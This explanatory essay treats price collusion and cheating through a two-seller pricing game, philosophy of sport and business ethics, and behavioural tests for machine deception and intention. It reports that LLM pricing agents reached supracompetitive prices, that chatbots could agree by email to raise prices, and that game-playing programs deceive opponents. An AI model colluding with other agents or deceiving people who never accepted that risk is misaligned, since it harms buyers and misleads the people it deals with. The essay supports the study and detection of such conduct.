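# Collusion and cheating by AI systems in markets and games

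## What are collusion, cheating and fair competition?

Collusion is coordination among competitors that benefits them at the expense of someone the contest is meant to serve. Shops that collude harm buyers, and two poker players who secretly share their cards harm the others at the table. Lawyers and economists have long treated collusion as something that people do, usually in private and on purpose. But software now sets prices, trades, negotiates and plays games, often against other software, and it has become hard to say when programs are colluding, whether they can cheat at all, and what fair competition between them would be.

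Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online sellers, such as booksellers, with the same stock. The manager of firm A is unhappy with thin margins and adopts a program that tries out pricing rules to find the most profitable one. The manager of firm B has recently done the same. Neither manager knows about the other's program or understands how the software works. Profits dip a little at first, then rise along with prices, and both eventually settle above where they started. The managers are delighted and leave the programs running. Shoppers now pay more, but the managers never communicated, and it is not obvious whether anyone has done something wrong.

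### A market with two sellers and two prices

The problem is easier to see in a much smaller market, where two sellers offer the same product and each unit costs them $1 to supply. Every round, 100 buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. To keep the arithmetic simple, each seller can charge only $3 or $2.50.

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers pay in total |
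| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $3 | $100 | $100 | $300 |
| A charges $2.50, B charges $3 | $150 | $0 | $250 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $75 | $75 | $250 |

Suppose the sellers compete only once. If B charges $3, A earns $150 by charging $2.50 and $100 by charging $3. If B charges $2.50, A earns $75 by matching that price and nothing by charging $3. A therefore does better at $2.50 whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both charge $2.50 and earn $75 each, although they would have earned $100 each if both had charged $3. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

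For the buyers this is good news. At $3 they would pay $50 more per round between them, and that $50 is exactly what the two sellers would gain. (In most real markets buyers lose more than sellers gain, because some people stop buying when the price goes up.)

The competitive price is the one at which no seller can gain in a single round by changing its own price, given the others' prices. In the example, it is $2.50. The competitive price can exceed cost because, as Harrington notes, a firm may have enough market power to charge more than cost without help from rivals. Here, it exceeds cost only because the sellers have just two prices to choose from. If they could charge anything, each would have reason to undercut the other by a cent, repeatedly, until the price was close to $1.

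The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a study of pricing by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), describes it as the price a single owner of both firms would charge. In this example it is $3, which gives a joint profit of $200 instead of $150. Any price above the competitive one is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

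### Why the high price can last

Real sellers usually compete repeatedly, which changes their incentives. Suppose the rounds never end and both sellers follow the same rule: charge $3 until either one undercuts, then charge $2.50 for ever. Each seller must then weigh the quick gain from undercutting against the losses from a permanent price war.

The result depends on how much a seller cares about later profit. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of $1 received one round from now. If δ is 0.8, $1 next round is worth 80 cents now, and $1 two rounds ahead is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 cents.

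A seller that sticks to $3 earns $100 in every round, which is worth

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns $150 once and $75 in every round after that, which is worth

150 + 75δ + 75δ² + … = 150 + 75δ / (1 − δ).

Sticking to $3 is at least as good as undercutting when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 100 ≥ 150(1 − δ) + 75δ, which simplifies to 75δ ≥ 50, so δ must be at least 2/3. Undercutting brings an extra $50 now but costs $25 in every later round, so a seller who gives later rounds enough weight will keep charging $3.

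Two thirds is a low threshold. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), relates the discount factor to an interest rate R through δ = 1 / (1 + R), so a δ of 2/3 corresponds to interest of 50 per cent per round. Hardly any business is that impatient when a round lasts a day or less, so sellers whose software changes prices many times a day will nearly always meet the threshold.

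The threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues give two conditions. The punishment must cost the undercutter enough to deter it, and the punishers must have an interest in carrying it out when the time comes. The price war in the example meets the second condition because $2.50 is the competitive price, so once both sellers charge it, neither gains by raising its price alone.

Their own textbook case has a lower threshold, 1/2. Sellers can charge any price, so a seller who undercuts by a cent captures almost the whole joint profit, which makes undercutting more tempting. But the price war that follows drives profit to zero, and this harsher punishment outweighs the larger temptation.

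The price war doesn't have to last forever either. Harrington calculates that when sellers value future profits almost as much as present ones, the number of rounds of punishment must be greater than the gain from undercutting divided by the loss in each round. With the numbers above, that is 50 / 25 = 2, so three rounds at $2.50 are enough, after which both sellers can return to $3.

Other changes make the high price harder to sustain. If a third seller joins, each earns about $67 at $3 and $50 in a price war, while an undercutter still makes $150, so the threshold for δ rises from 2/3 to 5/6. If there are only two sellers but each needs two rounds to notice that it has lost its customers, an undercutter collects $150 twice, and δ has to be at least about 0.82. If the sellers know which round is last, they can't sustain the high price at all. Nobody can punish an undercut in the last round,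 so both sellers undercut then. This means that neither can deter an undercut in the round before by threatening to punish it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The condition on δ shows when a price of $3 can last, but it doesn't predict that sellers will reach that price. Charging $2.50 in every round is also stable, however patient the two sellers are. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in telling which of the possible outcomes an industry will reach. Experiments are needed to find out whether learning software ever reaches $3.

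### When a high price is collusion, and of which kind

Suppose both sellers charge $3 because neither has ever tried $2.50. Buyers lose the same $50 a round, but the sellers are not coordinating. Harrington therefore defines collusion as firms keeping the price high through strategies that reward a rival for charging the high price and punish it for departing from it. His definition does not require that anyone intends or understands the scheme, which matters when the seller is a program.

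Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, insist on the same distinction and give an example of the error it prevents. In an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, learning programs restricted output and so raised prices, and the effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs cannot punish a rival for what it did in the last round, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy. The distinction matters in practice because a firm would soon replace software that misses easy profit, but has good reason to keep software that colludes well.

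Sellers can collude with or without communicating. In explicit collusion they communicate, as when rivals agree on a minimum price. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the classic example, in which two widget merchants meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together but are too afraid to go ahead because such pacts are illegal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives a modern equivalent, in which two chatbots representing different firms agree by email to raise prices together.

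In tacit collusion, sellers exchange no messages and only watch and react to each other. The standard example is a petrol station that matches the price across the street. If the second station matches every cut by the next morning, the first gains one day's extra custom and then sells at a lower margin, so it has little reason to cut its price. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as coordination without explicit agreement that raises prices or profits to the detriment of consumers. The harm can be the same as when sellers explicitly agree on prices, but the law treats the two very differently because most bans on price fixing require proof of an agreement.

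Sellers can collude just by watching each other's prices, but talking helps, mostly by letting them find the same price. This is easy in the example because $3 is the only high price on offer. If every cent between $2.50 and $3 were available, each seller would have to guess which price the other had in mind, and a wrong guess would look just like an undercut.

The line between the two is not always clear, because bidders can use a price to send a message. Harrington recounts how bidders in American auctions of radio spectrum between 1994 and 1998 used the last three digits of a bid to refer to other licences. According to the US Department of Justice, the company Omnipoint used such codes to offer rivals a deal not to bid against each other. The digits added at most $999 to a bid, while winning bids ran to over $2 million. Although they were formally part of a bid, the digits had nothing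 to do with the licence's value and served only to communicate with rivals.

### Measuring how far prices have risen

Researchers who run pricing experiments need a number that they can compare across markets. A common choice is the profit-gain index of Calvano and colleagues:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the two-seller market, the competitive profit is $75 each and the monopoly profit is $100 each. If the sellers average $90, the index is (90 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 15/25, or 0.6.

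A single number of this kind can result from different pricing patterns. The sellers might have charged $3 together in 60 per cent of rounds and $2.50 together in the rest. Or they might have charged $3 together in the same share of rounds and taken turns undercutting each other in the others, since a round with one undercutter also yields $75 per seller on average. Some studies, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, use prices in the formula instead of profits, which distinguishes these two histories. The first still gives 0.6, but the second gives 0.8, because the seller left at $3 raises the average price without selling anything.

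The index also covers only the sellers' side. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), an experiment in which language models set market prices, reports a matching index for buyers, where 1 is the competitive outcome and 0 is monopoly. A market with only GPT models as sellers scored −0.11, meaning buyers did worse than under a monopoly. The sellers did badly too, because prices had risen past the monopoly level, so a low profit figure doesn't prove that buyers got a good deal.

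The formula also needs two benchmarks, which an experimenter can calculate only because she specified how the buyers behave. In a real market nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price, a limitation that *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* acknowledges.

### Two things people call cheating

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, ran a campaign asking businesses whether they were "Cheating or Competing?" It used "cheating" to mean price fixing, bid rigging and sharing out markets. Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's acting chief executive, said when launching a campaign against cartels that cartels "cheat ordinary people as well as other businesses". In this sense, the two sellers cheat by holding the price at $3, and their victims are people outside the pact.

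Economists often use "cheating" for the opposite act. Ivaldi and colleagues use "cheating" on the collusive path to mean undercutting it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) likewise lists the ability to detect cheating among the things that a stable cartel needs. In this sense, the seller who drops to $2.50 cheats its partner, and the buyers get their $50 back. A clearer word for this is defection. The distinction matters because a program trained never to "cheat" on its partners could be very good at sustaining a cartel.

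### How a market differs from a game

Collusion requires someone outside the agreement to exploit. Two chess players alone at a board have nothing to collude about, since whatever one gains the other loses. In a tournament, however, two friends can agree on quick draws at the expense of the other players. Markets resemble games in having rules, rivals and a score, which is profit, but sellers always have buyers to exploit. When the price goes from $2.50 to $3, the sellers' joint profit rises by a third, and the extra money comes from the buyers.

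Friends may play chess simply because they enjoy it, but societies maintain markets because competition gets goods to buyers cheaply. Two sellers can therefore be content with each other's conduct and still defeat the purpose of their competition. Some cooperation may well help buyers, such as an agreement between sellers to use a common plug so that any charger fits. Idowu and colleagues define collusion as undesired cooperation, and they count where to draw the line between it and useful cooperation among the open problems for AI systems.

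Fair competition can hurt competitors. If one seller charges $2.50 and its rival charges $3, the cheaper seller takes every customer and earns a profit of $150, while the rival earns nothing. That is how competition should work. Suppose instead that the cheaper seller had broken into its rival's computer and blocked a price cut, so that the rival was stuck at $3. Profits and prices would be the same, but few people would call it fair. The difference is in how the seller won, and philosophers disagree about what makes a way of winning count as cheating.

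## What separates cheating from hard but legitimate competition?

Most of the philosophy of cheating is about sport, where the rules are written and referees enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) gives two problems with defining cheating as breaking the rules on purpose to gain an advantage. An athlete who flouts an unwritten norm can seem to cheat without breaking any rule. A player may also break a rule only to make up for an earlier injustice, such as a referee's mistake that favoured the other side. Philosophers have tried several better definitions, which differ on what counts as cheating in sport and differ even more on whether sellers who fix a price are cheating.

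### Cheating as breaking the rules

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A player tries to achieve a goal using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, and the player accepts them just because they make the activity possible. Golfers, for example, accept that they can't carry the ball to the hole by hand, because otherwise they wouldn't be playing golf.

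Suits concluded from this that a cheat can't really win, because nobody can win a game without playing it, and nobody is playing it while breaking its rules. Philosophers call this the logical incompatibility thesis. It seems right about someone who "checkmates" an opponent by moving a bishop like a knight, but wrong about Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher whom many fans suspected of throwing the illegal spitball. Craig Lehman raised the example in 1981, asking whether anyone seriously believes that no baseball was played whenever Perry pitched.

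Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends Suits's definition of playing a game through a paradox taken from Michael Ridge. The paradox consists of four claims that can't all be true: anyone playing a game at a given moment is following its rules at that moment, anyone cheating at a game is breaking its rules, anyone cheating at a game is playing it, and cheating is possible. Wolf-Root rejects the claim that cheats are playing. He argues that a golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre with her foot is not playing golf at that instant, though she may be playing just before and after. Suits defined playing a game, not the game itself, so one lapse doesn't invalidate the whole round.

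This is harder to say of someone who breaks a rule from start to finish. Wolf-Root imagines a sprinter, Justin, who wins four Olympic races, all with banned drugs in his blood. He answers that games can be nested inside one another. Justin played and won four 100-metre dashes, but those dashes were only moves in a larger game, the Olympic 100 metres. The larger game has rules against drugs, so Justin never played it.

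Wolf-Root assigns the drug rules only to the larger game because nobody can detect a breach of them during the race, and he holds that a game can't have a rule whose breach is undetectable within it. He admits that this principle has difficulties, for instance when only the quarterback can feel that the football is too soft. The principle is also odd because most people think of cheating as a breach that nobody notices at the time.

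In *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, MacRae (2023) accepts Suits's thesis for chess but rejects it for team sports. The rules of chess specify every permitted move, so an illegal move is void. In ice hockey, a slow player who grabs a faster opponent also breaks a rule, but the foul is part of the game and the referee penalises it. Referees miss some fouls, so whether cheats ever win is a question of fact, and MacRae answers that they sometimes do.

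This seems right about hockey, but it doesn't cover every way of cheating at chess. A player who secretly consults a computer makes only valid moves, but he breaks a rule about how he may choose them.

Foul play doesn't seem to require breaking a written rule either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an 1887 baseball game in which Reddy Mack of Louisville crossed home plate and then got in the Brooklyn catcher's way so that a teammate could score too. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a runner when he scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. The philosopher J. S. Russell argues that the ruling was right because baseball is meant to test running, batting, throwing and catching, and would have turned into wrestling if such interference were allowed.

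### Cheating as breaking a shared understanding

Fred D'Agostino proposed in 1981 that a game consists of its rules and its ethos, the unofficial conventions that determine how players and officials apply the rules. Footballers kick the ball out of play when someone is hurt, although no rule requires it. Amateurs in a park often ignore the offside rule, which is crucial in a World Cup final. Sigmund Loland, a philosopher of sport, considers cheating an intentional breach of this ethos. Anyone who enters a competition tacitly agrees to play as the others do, and cheats take advantage of opponents who keep to that agreement.

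This account explains why cheating is wrong better than a rulebook can, because it identifies a victim who held back while the cheat did not. Its weakness is that a sport's ethos can be corrupt. If every team in a league spat at its opponents, spitting would be part of the ethos there. Loland concedes in *Fairness in sport* that describing a sport's ethos doesn't justify it, and that there have been corrupt ones in the history of sport.

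There may also be no single ethos to breach. Haiven (2026), in *Capitalism cheats*, cites Mia Consalvo's research on video-game players, some of whom respect only skill while others admire a daring exploit of the rules. The problem is worse in a market. If every firm in a trade has fixed prices for decades, the shared understanding is that nobody undercuts, and a seller that cuts its price breaches it.

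### The strategic foul: a price or a sanction?

A basketball team that is narrowly behind with seconds left will often foul an opponent on purpose. The foul stops the clock and gives the opponent free throws, after which the fouling team has a chance to get the ball back. *Revisiting fair play* (2005) distinguishes between accidental fouls, deliberate fouls that the player tries to hide, and deliberate fouls for which the player is willing to take the penalty. The basketball foul is the third kind, because the player breaks a rule to gain an advantage but deceives nobody.

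Strict followers of Suits condemn deliberate fouling. Others reply that only some rules are constitutive, meaning that they define what counts as playing. Players can break the other rules, called regulative rules, and still be playing, but they incur a penalty. Graham McFee doubts that anyone can sort rules this way. A footballer who stops one attack with her hand commits a foul within football, but if all the players used their hands all the time, they would be playing something else. Whether the rule seems regulative or constitutive therefore depends on how often players break it.

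The dispute is then about what the penalty is for. In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a sanction, such as a fine for dangerous driving, which people suffer for doing what is forbidden, from a price, such as a bridge toll, which they pay for doing what is permitted. Robert Simon, a philosopher of sport, argued that some penalties in games work as prices. If two free throws are a fair price for stopping the clock, a team that fouls on purpose to stop it is doing something the game permits.

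MacRae argues instead that penalties exist to restore an earned advantage that a foul took away, and to deter further fouls. If he is right, a successful strategic foul is evidence that the penalty is badly set, because a team that fouls on purpose expects to be better off even after the penalty. Basketball's rules give some support to both views. Free throws resemble a fixed price for a foul, but an NBA player who commits six fouls has to leave the game, which is not how prices normally work.

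Breaking a rule can still be cheating when players treat the penalty as a price. A driver who regards parking fines as the cost of a convenient space is still parking illegally. Similarly, a firm might budget for price-fixing fines, but its customers never agreed to be overcharged.

### Cheating as unearned victory

In *A functional analysis of cheating and corruption in sports*, MacRae provisionally defines cheating, in central cases, as violating the norms of a sport "in the service of obtaining false or unearned victory" for the cheat. The violation must be both morally wrong and what MacRae calls functionally wrong, which means that it stops the contest from serving its purpose. Contests are meant to bring out excellence and provide other goods to players and spectators.

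Rosie Ruiz's win at the 1980 Boston Marathon illustrates his point. She joined the race less than a mile from the finish, was declared the winner, and kept the title for about a week. Because she had skipped most of the course, her win showed none of the endurance that a marathon is meant to test.

The definition doesn't require an unfair advantage. Suppose two teams each deliberately injure the other's best player, and the two players were equally good, so neither team gains an advantage. Oliver Leaman, who argued in 1981 that cheating can add skill and interest to a sport, would see no unfairness as long as both sides had the same option. MacRae still calls it cheating because the contest no longer shows what the best players can do, which is as much a loss for spectators as for the players.

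MacRae calls players who take bribes to lose corrupt, but he denies that they are cheats. They wreck the contest, but they are trying to lose it, and the unearned victory goes to the other team. Two sellers who agree to stay at $3 resemble these players more than they resemble Ruiz, because they make money by no longer trying to beat each other, even by foul means.

An unearned victory doesn't necessarily involve cheating either. According to Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play*, the philosopher Nicholas Dixon lists several reasons a contest can fail to identify the better competitor. They include referees' errors, gamesmanship (such as coughing just as an opponent is about to putt), and cheating, which he understands as deceitful rule-breaking. A team that wins because of a referee's error hasn't cheated, even though its victory is unearned. MacRae's definition therefore needs its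 reference to violated norms, which again raises the question of which norms count.

### Is "cheating" a useful word at all?

Russell, who defended the umpire's 1887 decision, doubts that cheating is a distinct kind of wrong. He argues that once we set aside the features that some cases of cheating lack, we are left with improper advantage-seeking, which also describes theft and fraud. Even that description may be too narrow, because a golfer who claims a better handicap than he deserves gains no advantage over anyone, and a person who cheats at solitaire has no opponent. Russell would rather examine each case by the principles that make sense of the practice in which it occurs.

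MacRae replies that a definition should fit the central cases, and solitaire is a marginal one. He also thinks Russell overlooks a difference between cheating and theft. Most honest dealings leave both sides better off, so a thief stands out by making someone else lose. But in a contest somebody loses even when everyone behaves perfectly, so the existence of a loser can't be what is wrong with cheating.

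The legal philosopher Stuart Green has tried to define cheating with the precision that Russell finds missing. As Haiven quotes him, a cheat must break a fair and evenly enforced rule, intending to gain an advantage over someone in the same "cooperative, rule-governed relationship". Green adds that the rule must be regulative rather than constitutive, meaning that it governs the practice but doesn't define it. Wolf-Root holds almost the reverse, that a cheat stops playing the game by breaking a constitutive rule. Green's definition also requires intent, and whether a program can have intent is a separate question.

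MacRae is more convincing about sport, where clear cases such as Ruiz's are easy to find. In markets, Russell's advice to avoid the word "cheating" looks more useful. Economists and regulators already use it for opposite acts, and it adds nothing to an exact account of what a seller did and whom it harmed.

### Is business a game with its own morals?

Albert Carr, an American business writer, gave a well-known defence of hard dealing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968). Poker players deceive each other with a clear conscience because everyone at the table expects it. Carr thought business was the same kind of game, and that executives who bluff in a negotiation do nothing worse than poker players. He argued that a company may choose whatever strategy is most profitable, as long as it stays within the law.

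However, Carr did not accept every tactic in poker. Keeping an ace up one's sleeve is cheating, and he also disapproved of players who obey the letter of the rules but get their opponents drunk or collude by secretly teaming up with another player. If such collusion is unethical even where no written rule forbids it, then players owe each other more than obedience to the rules, and it is hard to see why a company should owe only obedience to the law.

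A larger problem with the comparison is that only people who chose to play can lose money to a poker bluff, while the 100 buyers in the two-seller market haven't joined a game by buying something they need.

Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) examines the claim that a professional role permits what would be wrong without it. He begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, later executed him, and then put to death one defeated faction after another during the Revolution. Each time, Sanson could say that he was only doing his job. Applbaum concludes that a role can't ordinarily make an otherwise wrong act morally permissible. A lawyer who misleads a court has still misled it even if she calls it zealous advocacy. By the same reasoning, managers can't excuse price fixing by saying that their job is to make money.

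But ordinary competition also harms people, as when a seller with lower prices takes all its rival's customers. If having a role doesn't excuse harming others, this harm needs a justification too.

### Why competition is allowed to hurt

Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, starts from economists' distinction between transactions in a market and transactions inside an organisation. People inside a firm are supposed to cooperate, and a manager who treated her colleagues as rivals would be doing wrong. Transactions between firms are competitive. Heath complains that many business ethicists miss this difference and write a single moral code for both.

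MacRae, who builds on Heath's work, argues that much of ordinary morality helps people escape situations in which each person's pursuit of self-interest leaves everyone worse off. A competition creates such a situation on purpose, so a kicker in American football who is about to win the game shouldn't stop to ask how he would feel if someone did this to him. A good sport will knock an opponent down during play and help him up after the whistle.

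The prisoner's dilemma between the two sellers is a situation of this kind, and society deliberately leaves them in it because buyers then pay less. *Game Theory* (Pendergraft, 2022) uses the same dilemma to introduce what Heath calls the market failures approach to business ethics. A seller is entitled to take its rival's customers without considering how the rival will feel because outsiders benefit.

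This is why a price pact is wrong on Heath's view even though it wrongs no competitor. Suppose the two sellers are the only ones in the market and freely agree to charge $3. Neither has deceived or harmed the other, and both earn more. But they are still pursuing their own profit without offering the low price that justified their freedom to do so, and the buyers pay $50 more.

The sellers' motive makes little difference. A seller that kept its price at $3 out of kindness to a struggling rival would still help impose the same cost on the same buyers. Kindness between competitors is a virtue once the competition is over, but during it, kindness may come at someone else's expense.

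Heath objects to companies exploiting market imperfections, not to their pursuit of profit, according to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of the same title. He believes that companies would have no further responsibility towards the environment if they bore every cost they impose on society and charged customers accordingly. A factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage exploits an existing imperfection, whereas sellers who fix a price create the imperfection they exploit.

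That difference matters because no real market is perfect, and a firm could hardly give up every advantage it gains from the imperfections. Suppose a firm is the only seller because it invented the product. It can charge $3 without a pact, and buyers lose the same $50. A supporter of Heath could say that the prospect of such profits encourages inventors, which also benefits outsiders. But then that benefit has to be weighed against the buyers' loss, and the appeal to outsiders no longer settles the case as quickly as it did for the pact.

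### Five cases

The table applies each account to the same five cases. None of these writers has judged all five, so the table extends ideas about sport to markets and ideas about business to sport. "Matching" means charging what a rival charges without any contact with it.

| Account | Poker bluff | Strategic foul | Matching a rival's price | Secret price pact | Defection from the pact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
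| Breaking the rules | Legitimate | Cheating, unless the rule is only regulative | Legitimate | Cheating if the rules of the market ban it | Legitimate |
| Breaking the ethos | Legitimate | Depends on the sport | Legitimate | Cheating, unless the whole trade does it | Legitimate, unless the whole trade colludes |
| Unearned victory | Legitimate: poker tests deception | Unsettled | Legitimate | Corrupt, but not cheating | Legitimate as competition |
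| Scepticism about the word | Nothing wrong | Depends on what the sport should test | Nothing wrong in itself | Wrong because buyers overpay | At most a broken promise |
| Business as poker | Legitimate | Legitimate if players expect it | Legitimate | Wrong if illegal | Legitimate |
| Roles excuse nothing | Legitimate: the players accepted the risk | Depends on what the players accepted | Legitimate | Wrong: buyers accepted nothing | A broken promise, whatever the seller's role |
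| Benefit to outsiders | Legitimate: no outsider pays | Depends on what it does to the contest | Depends on whether it lowers or props up the price | Wrong | Welcome |

The bluff is legitimate under all seven accounts, and hardly any of them gives a firm answer about the foul. The secret pact is wrong under nearly all of them, but under an account based on rules it is wrong only if a rule forbids it, and under one based on ethos only if the trade isn't already corrupt. The appeal to outsiders requires neither condition, which makes it the most useful of the seven for markets.

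Price matching is a hard case only under that account. As with the two petrol stations, matching a rival's price can pass on a low price or keep a high one in place.

MacRae describes a close parallel to defection in professional basketball. When a game is already decided, the leading team holds the ball until time runs out, and the losing team doesn't try to take it. Occasionally a player breaks this convention and scores, which annoys almost everyone. MacRae says that such a player has broken an implicit agreement but hasn't cheated, since he broke no rule of basketball and did what players normally do, which is compete. The same is true of the seller who drops to $2.50, who also has a stronger justification. The basketball convention spares tired players and does little harm to anyone else, whereas the price pact existed to take $50 a round from people who had no part in it.

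### Where cooperation becomes collusion

Basketball players who let the clock run out are cooperating with their opponents. MacRae denies that they are colluding, because they have no secret agreement and the result is no longer in doubt. If they behaved identically on the court in a close game, they would be deciding the result themselves at the expense of everyone who came to watch a contest.

The two sellers could also cooperate harmlessly. Suppose they share a delivery van, which lowers the cost of each unit from $1 to 90 cents, while they go on competing at $2.50. They save $10 a round between them, and no buyer pays more. To share a van, they must keep appointments, remember who did what, and respond if one of them stops paying for fuel. They would need the same abilities to hold the price at $3, so how well they work together doesn't show which arrangement they have. The two arrangements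 differ in where the sellers' extra money comes from, which is $10 in lower costs with the van and $50 from buyers with the pact.

Harmless cooperation can also make collusion easier. Two sellers who load the same van can see how much the other is selling. Each would notice immediately if the other undercut them, so both have less to gain from undercutting.

Idowu and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the task of telling cheating from hard but legitimate competition. They warn that supervisors of many AI systems would discourage cooperation that benefits everybody if they penalized every sign of coordination, but would allow collusion if they were too lax. Programs built from similar data may also behave alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues conclude that a supervisor needs a baseline for each setting that describes how the programs would behave if they were competing.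 Such a baseline may not be available for a new market run by software.

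## Can a machine cheat?

Loland's account of cheating requires an intentional breach of a game's ethos, and Green's requires an intention to gain an advantage. On both accounts, programs can't cheat if they can't intend anything. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, similarly argues that AI systems learn to optimise their behaviour using every option available to them, and that they have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive.

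Other researchers define intention by what an agent does and leave open whether it has a mind. People already judge each other partly in this way. If a woman would stop watering her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, that is good evidence that she waters them to make them grow. A researcher can test a program the same way without knowing whether it understands anything.

### Deception defined by behaviour

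*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. It then replaces "belief" and "intentionally" with conditions on behaviour.

The main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows which it is, but the attacker sees only whether the defender retreats or stands firm. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for standing firm if strong or retreating if weak.

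Suppose the attacker attacks only when the defender retreats. A weak defender then gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by standing firm, so it stands firm, just as a strong one would. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the defender's strength from seeing it stand firm, and holding back is right nine times out of ten. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

To decide whether the weak defender has deceived the attacker, Ward and colleagues first ask what the attacker believes. By their definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. The attacker holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

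An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently if the effect had already been in place. A weak defender, for example, stands firm to prevent the attack. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2.

Finally, the deceiver must not believe the false claim. The defender stands firm whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the claim that it is strong, so by the definition it doesn't believe that claim. The weak defender therefore meets every condition for having deceived the attacker.

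The conditions rule out innocent errors. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball "in" misleads the player but believes the call. A submarine that honestly reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel may unintentionally mislead the receiver.

Oddly, this definition of belief implies that a strong defender doesn't believe it is strong, even though it can see that it is, because it would also have stood firm if it were weak. This does no harm in the war game, since the attacker is right when the defender is strong, and nobody is deceived. But it shows that an agent can know something without acting on it, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions.

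### Testing a program for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have served it just as well had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. This separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have lit the fire if he had been sure of getting the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been sure to burn anyway.

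Researchers can apply this test to software by fixing an outcome and watching whether the behaviour changes. In the video game CoinRun, the player must collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on such levels, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The program therefore did not intend to get the coin, although in training it had always appeared to. A program trained with coins in varied places stopped running to the end once it had the coin.

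An experimenter can apply the same test to the two sellers who both charge $3 by holding the rival's price at $3 whatever the first seller does, and letting the first seller's program learn of the change. A program that charged $3 to keep its rival there no longer has a reason to, and will drop to $2.50 and earn $150 a round instead of $100. A program that charged $3 because it had never tried anything else will behave as it did before. This is Harrington's distinction between collusion and a price that is high for some other reason, and it doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts.

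The test can also give wrong results. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, because it refused once he had the knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger. The test works only if the experimenter changes the outcome and nothing else, which is hard to do by adding words to a prompt. Very simple devices also pass, such as a thermostat, which stops heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

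A further difficulty is that even human cheats rarely intend to break a rule in this sense. Rosie Ruiz skipped most of the Boston Marathon course in order to win, and would presumably have been just as pleased if the rules had allowed it. Breaking them was a side effect, like Alice's car. She was a cheat because she knew she was breaking them. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) recounts a similar approach to programs by the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, who suggest that an AI system could show disregard for the law if it forms strategies to reach its goals, is aware of its legal duties and acts against them anyway. It is fairly easy to show that a program acts in order to win, but much harder to show that it knows it is breaking a rule.

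### When the rules permit deception

A player can deceive an opponent without cheating. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and don't have to keep their promises. Meta built a program called Cicero to play the game against people and negotiate in ordinary language. If such a program promises to support an ally and then attacks, it may well meet every condition for deception in the war game. But as Rovatsos points out, backstabbing is as common in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker, and the rules allow both. He adds that people who play against an AI should know that it can bluff them.

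His argument about the rules doesn't depend on his claim that AI systems lack intentions, because a game that allows lies allows deliberate ones too. But it assumes the other players know that a program might lie. A bluff is legitimate because players have accepted the risk of being deceived, and someone who thinks programs can't lie hasn't accepted that risk when playing against one.

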